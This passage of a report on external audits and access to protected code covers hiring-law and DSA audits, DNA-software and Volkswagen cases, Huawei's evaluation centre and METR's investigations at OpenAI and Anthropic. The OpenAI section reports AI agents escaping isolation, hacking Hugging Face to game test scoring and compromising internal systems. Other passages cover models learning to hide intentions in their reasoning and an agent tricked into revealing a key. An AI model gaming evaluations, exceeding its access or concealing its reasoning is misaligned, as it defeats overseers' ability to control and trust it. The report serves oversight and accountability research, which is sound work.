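| Record of enforcement | The city found one problem at 32 companies; state auditors found at least 17 potential ones | The Commission has fined X after its own investigation and tolerated missing audit conclusions |

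Secrecy harmed some New York audits because vendors and non-disclosure agreements kept data from auditors. But trade secrets do not explain most of the law's failures. The audit requires no source code or weights, and a vendor could supply applicants' results without revealing how the tool works. Lawmakers chose to let employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, and chose not to set a limit on the impact ratio or create a central register of audits. The misdirected complaints and the problems the city overlooked were failures of enforcement.

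For the DSA, the causes are harder to separate. Auditors have strong access rights on paper, so their shallow tests are probably due more to vague standards and methods borrowed from financial auditing than to limited access. The legal text does not specify how large an effect a recommender setting must have, or how accurately a platform must identify minors. TikTok may have withheld the evidence that KPMG lacked, or may never have recorded it. Redactions prevent the public from judging how thorough the audits were, but the Commission receives the full reports.

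Neither law came with a control group, so the record can't show whether candidates or platform users are better off than they would have been without the audits. Nobody knows the impact ratios of New York employers before 2023, or of those that have published nothing since. The record does show that particular things happened, such as X's change of auditor, and it is strongest where two parties examined the same material. The Comptroller's review is valuable because the city and the state looked at the same 32 companies, so the choice of companies can't explain the difference in what they found.

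Researchers could better estimate the effect of Local Law 144 by studying a vendor that sells the same tool in New York and in cities without an audit law. If impact ratios rose in New York after July 2023 but not elsewhere, the law would be a likely cause. But the vendor would have to release data that auditors hired under the law have struggled to get.

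## Cases in which outsiders sought or gained access to protected code

New York's hiring law gives auditors no right to read code, but judges and governments have sometimes ordered or arranged such access. In the best-known cases, outsiders wanted to examine software that rates defendants, interprets DNA, controls car engines, runs telephone networks or decides who gets cheaper electricity. Most of these are older programs whose rules people wrote by hand, so outsiders can learn more from their code than from that of a learned model.

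### A secret score at sentencing

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, relying partly on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS had rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Loomis wanted to know how the program weighed its inputs and calculated the score. CDT's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017) recounts that the court refused him this information because the developer considered it a trade secret.

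On appeal, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered objections that secrecy prevented defendants from challenging the scientific validity of COMPAS and that the program took gender into account. In 2016 it ruled 7–0 that judges could use the score within certain limits. Sentencing courts must receive several warnings. According to eDiscovery Daily, one is that the developer has invoked secrecy to withhold how the program weighs its factors. This warning may make a judge more careful, but it doesn't help the judge or the defendant find out whether a particular score is wrong.

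Loomis could have investigated his second objection, about the use of sex, without seeing the method. Entering the same answers for a man and for a woman, as in the paired test of the bank's loan model, would have shown whether sex affected the score. To learn whether including sex made the scores more accurate, the defence would also have needed records of who later reoffended.

### New York's DNA software

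A DNA sample from a crime scene often contains material from several people. Forensic programs compare two explanations of such a mixture by calculating a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data, if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data, if an unrelated person contributed instead)

The program calculates a ratio for each of several locations in the genome and multiplies them. If three locations give 50, 20 and 0.1, the result is 100, which means the data are 100 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if the suspect did not. If the program left out the third location, which favours the suspect, it would report 1,000.

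New York City's medical examiner developed one of these programs, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 to 2017, according to ProPublica. For years the office successfully opposed requests for the source code, so defence lawyers built their own version from the published method. In an account for CSAFE, a forensic statistics research centre, they report that their program often gave the same answers as FST but sometimes gave different ones. They could not tell which program was at fault.

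In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in a federal case that the code was relevant and let the defence examine it under a protective order, which limits who may see material and what they may do with it (ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* gives the dates). Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer hired by the defence, found a function that dropped a location from the calculation when the frequencies of the genetic variants there added up to more than 0.97. The program did not notify users when this happened. According to *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, the function contradicted the method the laboratory had described in testimony and in peer-reviewed papers.

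Critics argued that the function tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Dropping a location can have that effect, as the invented example shows, but dropping one that counts against the suspect would lower the ratio. Finding the hidden rule therefore did not establish how many of the 1,350 results were misleading. That would require rerunning the cases with and without the rule.

ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that Caproni lifted the protective order in October 2017 at the request of journalists, who published the code online. A company that hands over code under a protective order therefore runs the risk that a judge will later change the order. FST's release probably did little commercial harm, because the software belonged to a public laboratory that had stopped using it. The review may not have caused the laboratory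 to drop FST, since the defence lawyers recall that a replacement was already under way in late 2016.

### TrueAllele and the terms of inspection

In a New Jersey murder case, some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for conventional analysis. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company whose program, TrueAllele, linked the defendant, Corey Pickett, to a revolver. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code to challenge the program's reliability before trial.

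Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, replied that the code was a trade secret in a market with at least ten other groups. Perlin argued that access was unnecessary because more than 30 validation studies had tested the program, and the defence could try it online. The company was willing to allow an inspection, but the two sides could not agree on the terms, which the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) sets out in detail:

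| | Company and prosecutors | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Supervised viewing, without running the code | Viewing on an isolated computer, with any necessary software |
| Notes | By hand only | Notes, excerpts and screenshots of relevant lines |
| Rivals | At first, no expert with an interest in competing products | No expert with a commercial or employment interest in competing products |
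| Breach | Automatic liability of $1 million, and $3 million of insurance | Civil and criminal penalties for wilful breaches |

TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Perlin estimated that reading them at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years, apparently to show that the request was unreasonable. The judges took the estimate as proof that inspecting the code with pen and paper would be useless. They also noted that a model order for patent cases in northern California, where the commercial stakes can be enormous, imposes no automatic financial liability and allows experts to print parts of the code.

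In February 2021 the court ordered the trial judge to give the defence access under a suitable protective order. This was outside-the-box access, which had to include the code, design documents, test records, bug reports and the log of changes.

The judges doubted that the validation studies could replace a review of the code. Seven of the 36 studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those and had advised on the seventh. None of the studies had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, told the court that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than all of the studies.

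The court's other argument was that nobody can check a likelihood ratio against a true value. The police can compare a breathalyser's reading with a blood test, but no equivalent test shows whether a ratio should be ten thousand or a million. The argument has limits, because researchers can mix DNA from known people and see whether the program identifies the right ones. This test can catch large errors but is less useful for judging the size of a ratio. The bank's loan model falls between the breathalyser and the DNA program, because the bank can compare its predictions with what borrowers repaid but will never learn whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted.

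Eighteen other courts had refused to order a review of TrueAllele. Several had relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, which relied on Perlin's testimony and on two studies he helped write.

The New Jersey judges were less careful with the evidence about STRmix, a rival program. They wrote that independent reviewers of its code had uncovered false results in 60 cases, but their footnote quotes a newspaper report that the likelihood ratios in the original and corrected statements appeared to be the same. They also conceded elsewhere that testing, rather than reading the code, had first revealed the program's errors. Thirteen days after the ruling, STRmix (2021) said that several briefs submitted to the court contained incorrect information about its software. STRmix is therefore a weaker example than FST of a program with a fault that only a code review could find.

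The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (March 2021) reported that outside reviewers of TrueAllele began with pen and paper and then won an electronic copy that they could run and test. Gaining access does not show that the program has a serious fault, and the New Jersey court was careful not to suggest that it did.

### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

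Regulators used to test a car's emissions mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed these tests. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

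Road tests of Volkswagen cars needed no access to the software. They showed that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions for more than a year. It admitted using software to cheat after regulators repeated the tests and refused to approve new models. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015 (The Morning Paper's *How they did it* (2017)).

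Later code analysis explained how the cheating worked. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues examined firmware, the finished program installed in an engine's computer, without needing the carmaker's permission. The program compared the car's progress with the standard test schedules. The engine kept its emissions low while the two matched and could switch to a dirtier mode when they didn't. The researchers then wrote a tool to search for the same mechanism in other versions, and reported a potential defeat device in more than 400 of about 900 firmware images spanning eight years. They also described a different device in cars made by Fiat Chrysler.

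Investigators learned from the road tests that something was wrong, and from the code which versions might be affected and under what conditions. Code analysis alone might have missed the problem, since a function that adjusts an engine to driving conditions can have an innocent purpose. According to UC San Diego, where some of the researchers worked, carmakers activated the code by entering particular parameters. Two cars with the same code could therefore behave differently, as can two loan models with the same code but different weights.

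### The Huawei centre

The British government wanted to know whether equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, was safe to use in the country's telephone networks. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, where specialists examine the company's source code and products for the government and the network operators. The centre belongs to Huawei's British subsidiary, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Huawei pays for it and employs its staff.

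Several arrangements limit Huawei's influence over the centre. Staff generally need Developed Vetting, the most thorough British security clearance, according to The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019). The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chairs an oversight board that publishes annual reports. Outside accountants have also checked each year whether the centre operates independently of Huawei's headquarters. Huawei still pays the staff, as a company pays its in-house auditors, and one of its senior executives has served as the board's deputy chair.

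The board's reports were critical despite Huawei's funding. In 2019 the board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security, though it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them (Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019)). The 2020 report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use. The board also said it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its plan to fix the underlying problems, according to Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*.

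The centre also struggled to prove that it was reading the right code. A program called a compiler turns source code, which is text, into the binary file that runs on the equipment. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reports that the NCSC wanted the centre to be able to build a binary from its own copy of the code and show that it was equivalent to the one installed in British networks. But the result can depend on the compiler's version, its settings and even the time of day, so the same source code can produce different files unless the developer controls the whole process. Huawei's process was not good enough for this. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* points out that, until Huawei fixed it, the company could in principle have shown the centre a clean version and installed another. Some identical hardware also ran different software versions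 in different parts of a network.

The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress on this problem and on flaws from earlier reports. But the centre was still finding new flaws, and the board saw "no overall improvement" in quality during 2020. More than ten years of access had given the government a detailed picture of Huawei's engineering but had not brought that engineering up to the standard the government expected. The government decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from 5G networks after US sanctions on its chip supply, so the decision is not good evidence of what the code reviews achieved.

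Huawei's secrets do not appear to have reached its competitors through the centre, but a government can also misuse what it learns. The Shape of Code's blogger wondered whether GCHQ might spy on people by exploiting the flaws that the centre found. The blogger offered no evidence, but a foreign company might reasonably want an auditor with no links to an intelligence agency.

### Two European rulings

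In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the check had worked, and Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 on how to settle such disputes under data-protection law.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see (Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access*). National law cannot exclude access as a general rule to protect trade secrets (Lawyersweek's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). A company also cannot satisfy the customer's right by handing over a complex formula, because the explanation has to be concise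 and intelligible.

Under this ruling, an applicant whom the bank's loan model automatically rejects could ask which information counted against the application and how. The bank could no longer withhold the answer just by calling it secret. But the applicant gets an explanation of only one decision, and the authority sees only the information in dispute, which may not include the weights or the records needed to test whether the explanation is true. Checking whether the model treats a whole district unfairly would take a wider investigation.

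Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025. Its ruling, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, concerned BOSCO, a government program that decides whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a result. It gives no reasons when it finds an applicant ineligible. Civio, a non-profit organisation that monitors public institutions, asked for the source code in 2018. It won the right to see technical specifications and test results, but the government and two lower courts refused to release the code.

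The government objected mainly because it owned the copyright and feared that attackers would study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach tax records or data on victims of domestic violence. The country's cryptology centre said that disclosing any program's code made its vulnerabilities more serious.

The judges replied that a risk common to every program could not justify secrecy by itself, because otherwise nobody could ever obtain public source code. They thought outside scrutiny might also improve security, and pointed out that Spain had published the code of its Covid-19 contact-tracing app. They gave the copyright objection less weight because the state had built BOSCO for a public purpose and did not need to recover its investment in a market. The court suggested that the government could reduce the remaining risk by forbidding Civio to share the code or use it for other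 purposes, or by imposing a duty of confidentiality. It ordered the government to hand over the code.

Civio found some mistakes without the code. *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, published by Civio, says that the organization revealed significant errors in 2019, and Civio told the court that the program had wrongly refused widows. It wanted the code to check for other errors. BOSCO is supposed to turn written regulations into instructions, so a reader can compare the code with the regulations almost line by line. Civio's timeline of the case ends with the ruling, so it is unclear whether the government has complied.

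A private lender could argue that its case differs from BOSCO because the lender competes in a market and Spain's transparency law gives the public access to information held by the state. The court also stressed that no independent authority was supervising such programs, so the argument for giving the code to a private organisation is weaker if a regulator does examine a bank's model.

### Why the known cases may mislead

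These cases became public because somebody went to court, published a report or exposed a fraud. Reviews that find nothing attract less attention, and a company and its auditor may keep even a serious finding confidential. The FST and Volkswagen cases therefore do not show that most secret code contains a hidden fault. However, refusals of access can leave faults undiscovered. Nobody knows what a reviewer would have found in COMPAS in 2016 or in TrueAllele when the eighteen other courts refused access.

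Many of the reviewers also worked for one side. Adams examined FST for the defence and had reason to look for faults, while Perlin had a financial reason to deny that TrueAllele needed examining. Other experts can now read FST's published code and confirm the hidden function without relying on a reviewer's word, but opinions about code that remains secret are harder to check.

No reviewer in these cases appears to have leaked protected code. This is only weak evidence that protective orders and supervised access work, because companies rarely disclose leaks and most of the reviews involved only a few people. A leak could also do more damage today, because someone who stole a language model's weights could use them immediately, while a rival who obtained TrueAllele's source would first have had to understand 170,000 lines of mathematical code.

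### What carries over to learned models

A learned model's rule is in its weights, so a reviewer would find no line in its code like the one that dropped data in FST. But programmers still write the software around the model. The bank's program might discard applications with a missing income figure, or treat the figure as zero, before they reach the model. A code review could find such a rule, but queries might miss it unless the auditor thought to submit an application with the income left blank.

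Pickett's lawyers were right to insist on being able to run TrueAllele. Reading its code by hand would have been slow, and an auditor would learn almost nothing by reading the billions of weights in a learned model. An order for access to such a model should therefore allow the auditor to run it, change its inputs and record the results. The ban on experts with ties to competitors would work equally well for AI.

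The methods used to investigate Volkswagen apply only partly to AI models. Auditors can copy the road tests by comparing a model's answers under test with its behaviour in ordinary use, for instance by checking the bank's test results against its past decisions. The later code search is harder to copy because it relied on recognising a mechanism that engineers had written. A learned model could come to behave differently under test without anyone programming it to, and an auditor would then have no known piece of code to search for.

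Huawei's problem is partly easier with AI, because an auditor can immediately check whether two files of weights are identical, without a compiler. But a match does not prove that the bank uses that file for real decisions. Cryptographic proofs are meant to show this. If the bank retrained the model the following month, the auditor would also have to repeat the comparison.

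## Outside investigators and reviewers inside AI companies

The lawyers who read the DNA programs needed a judge to order access. Some AI companies have since voluntarily let outsiders read confidential records, on terms that the companies largely set. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, has published the terms of several of these engagements, including what it saw and what the company could stop it from publishing.

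### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could cheat.

OpenAI investigated the incident itself and brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. METR had just proposed that independent researchers should conduct such investigations or at least review them (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

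*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms on which OpenAI let in three outside investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked under contract to METR. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises and then invited them back twice, for six days in total. METR took no fee but accepted free computing credits, and the three used about $400,000 worth.

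They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only being tested?
- What instructions had the agents received?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

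OpenAI asked for the last question. The first six resemble questions in METR's proposal, but the agreement left out three other topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. An auditor examining the bank's loan model on similar terms could establish how the model treated one district in one fortnight, but not whether it treated other districts the same way or why the bank's controls had missed the problem.

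The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. This may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the scope as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and went on compromising its own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either activity.

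### Getting complete records and reading them

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data.

The investigators also could not query the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and stated that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore had generous outside-the-box access to records but not even black-box access to the main model, so they could not test how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

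For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out in a private draft that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then used a simpler search, for any agent that had interacted with the main message board, and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had.

To see what was still missing, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. This is a practical way to address the completeness problem Brundage and colleagues described. An auditor at the bank could draw refusal letters at random and look for each one in the logs. The check would fail if a company withheld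 both the message and the matching transcript, but that requires more careful deception than leaving out a few files.

The records were harder to read than to obtain because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. OpenAI raised the processing limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

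The AI agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents' summaries also tended to describe the hacking agents' conduct too kindly, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some summaries were deliberately misleading. In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported the investigators' warning that this reliance on AI could weaken their findings. The investigators thought a human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but three people could not have read that much in six days.

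The free credits were worth about as much as an entire audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels. Without them, an outsider with the same right to the records would have had to pay that much or leave most of the transcripts unread.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information from their report. The Illinois law, by comparison, will let a company redact only for listed reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety.

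The first page of the investigators' report carries a "redaction summary statement", which says that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Whenever OpenAI wanted to remove something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to describe the gap. According to one note, for example, OpenAI removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. If they had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, the first-page statement would have had to disclose that it existed. Readers can therefore learn that something important is missing without learning what it is. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had carried almost the same statement.

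The statement applies only to the investigators' conclusions and depends on their judgement of what is important. OpenAI could have removed a fact about how training produced the behaviour without making the statement false, because that question was out of scope. The statement also can't cover records that OpenAI never showed the investigators.

OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning the public could read. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets and marked places where they were unsure what the original meant. Two of the seven questions concerned the agents' reasoning and attempts at concealment, for which the exact words are the best evidence. A fixed limit is also a crude way to protect secrets,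 because a harmless excerpt counts toward it as much as a revealing one.

### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI redacted and commented on the draft, and the investigators responded by making corrections and revising the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, they acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They also did not want to discourage companies from sharing information about incidents, and knew that their report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders next time. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting ...", but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

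Brundage and colleagues had predicted that even evaluators who take no fee would face pressure, and the footnote is unusually direct evidence that this pressure affects what outsiders write. It does not identify the affected passages, so a reader can't tell whether the pressure softened a few adjectives or changed how prominently a finding appeared. METR's dependence on AI companies also extends beyond a single investigation. It states on its website that they have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

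Some readers thought the terms ruled out independence. One commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The commenter argued that OpenAI could redact what it disliked, stop the free credits, or decline to invite anyone after the next incident, yet still gained the publicity of an independent investigation. They praised the investigators, blamed OpenAI for the terms, and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. Another commenter objected to the small team, the narrow scope and the use of a model that had taken part in the attack. Others replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice, and that a limited outside report was much better than having only the company's own.

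Wijk and colleagues consider the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, answered their questions and gave them more data when they asked.

The critics are right that OpenAI had control. It decided what was in scope and which non-public facts could appear, and nothing obliged it to cooperate again. But "in any sense" is too strong, because the investigators worked for other organisations and reached their own conclusions. The critics learned about the narrow scope, the redactions and the missing model from the investigators' own report, and a company's in-house auditors would rarely publish such limitations.

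Whether this is a good precedent depends on what other companies copy. OpenAI helped most by supplying a much larger dataset after the investigators complained about the first, although the original two-day plan did not require it to. A company with more to hide could adopt the same scope and redaction rights but refuse a second visit.

The investigation was also not quite an audit, because it answered factual questions without comparing OpenAI's conduct with a stated standard. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

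### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models taking harmful actions on their own that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an in-house review and one by METR. METR had read a draft of the in-house review, so the two reviews were not separate tests and do not provide the missing comparison between in-house and external auditors.

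According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the report's full text, the version with its proposed redactions, and other internal material, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were sound, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

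The redactions were small and concerned how Anthropic filtered its training data, trained its models and changed them between generations, as well as the state of its internal research. METR found them justified, though one set, on how much Anthropic had scaled up its models, mattered to METR's assessment. Anthropic added a summary of that set at METR's suggestion. The public thus had an outside reviewer's word that the redacted material was what Anthropic said it was, an assurance the Illinois law does not provide for.

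METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that Anthropic had not withheld information about any surprising abilities of the model. One item concerned the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down, and its reasoning then becomes poor evidence of what it will do. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. METR's request for details led Anthropic to look further into information its staff had always had access to. Anthropic found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

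METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list. To test the answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic let it contact volunteers and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That person's account was largely consistent with Anthropic's, but a single interview is a weak check on the company's answers.

Two more reviews followed in 2026. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and five redacted passages. METR thought that publishing the passages would harm Anthropic somewhat and do little for the public, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm to itself. METR also corrected the reasons given for the redactions. One passage that Anthropic had withheld as intellectual property contained none, though it was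 commercially sensitive.

The next review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was more critical. METR agreed with Anthropic that the same model posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied on other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model met its threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally answered otherwise, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even 16 such answers would not have shown that the risk was very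 low.

| METR's work | What METR examined | Company's control over METR's text | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | A company report, with and without redactions | Review before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | A company report with five redactions | Redaction, and a veto over publication | METR reworded one minor point |
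| Anthropic, May 2026 | One section of a company report | Redaction, and a veto over publication | Nothing |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Transcripts and messages | Redaction of any non-public information | Excerpts limited to thirty; other details removed or paraphrased |

The veto was a serious limit on paper, because it allowed Anthropic to suppress the critical review of its survey. Anthropic did not use it. METR was allowed to tell the public that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact but not veto. OpenAI had already moved in that direction, although it still had to approve the whole post when METR reviewed its safety tests for an open-weight model in 2025. METR (2025) disclosed this condition of the non-disclosure agreement at the top of the post.

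Companies can also influence a review by improving their own report before it comes out. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Much of the difference came from Anthropic fixing the problems, which is a good result, but readers could not see what those problems had been. In 2026 METR published its reviews of both the original and the revised reports, with a list of the issues it had dropped. For the May review, METR (2026) recommended reading the original.

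### Whether METR kept the secrets safe

BSA argues that every outside auditor adds another place from which secrets can leak, and METR's record offers a way to check this. On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year.

In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the software, and a fault in it silently switched off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker got one of the agents to reveal a key that gave access to public models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 in credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use huge numbers of tokens and the free credits had no spending limit. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, and METR found no sign that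 the attacker got beyond the one key.

The second incident came closer to what BSA fears. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to the most advanced AI models probed METR's systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally put a search tool online with a bug that let people query a database of unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but it mistakenly included some output from sensitive models, a category that covers private models and hidden reasoning. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it to METR, which paid a reward. The hackers had also tried the tool in passing, but METR believes they did not discover the bug or read any non-public data.

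METR's security controls had already helped it obtain a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of an organisation's controls on a given date. As at Equifax, well-designed controls did not ensure good practice. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual spending.

These incidents support BSA's claim that outside evaluators create new risks. They are weaker evidence that outsiders leak important secrets, since METR found no sign that anyone had read its sensitive data or that its most confidential data, such as details of companies' training methods, had been exposed. METR was assessing itself, although it worked with an outside security firm. It also showed the disclosure to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes at their request.

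The exposed output was on METR's own systems. A fault in METR's website could not have exposed records that never left a developer's premises, which is a good reason to keep the most sensitive material there. But developers' systems are not perfectly secure either. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into parts of its infrastructure. A developer should therefore consider how much an auditor adds to the risk it already runs.

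### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

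The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

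Both sides could be partly right. Talking to METR may have been part of Korbak's work, and OpenAI may still have had rules about what to share and how. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what information was involved and what the policies allowed. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets even with an evaluator it has invited in, because METR's safeguards protect only what METR knows to be sensitive.

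Whichever account is correct, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. The nine researchers who spoke to Wijk and colleagues in the summer explained how OpenAI had put the datasets together, which the investigators could not have learned from the transcripts alone. Employees who are unsure whether a helpful answer might count as a breach have good reason to say less. A company could reduce that risk by naming in its access agreement the subjects that staff may discuss with the investigators and promising not to punish them for doing so. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which it links to the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of access equal to an employee's.

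## Ways to give an outside auditor controlled access

OpenAI and METR negotiated the terms of their investigation for a single incident, but a company that faces an audit every year needs a standing arrangement. Some arrangements limit where auditors work, what they copy and what they publish. Others use special hardware or cryptography to give auditors a result without showing them the weights. Limits on auditors suit an open-ended search and are already in use, but the company has to trust the auditor. The technical methods require less trust, but researchers have tried them mostly on small models and on questions they could state exactly in advance.

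### Reading secret material on the company's premises

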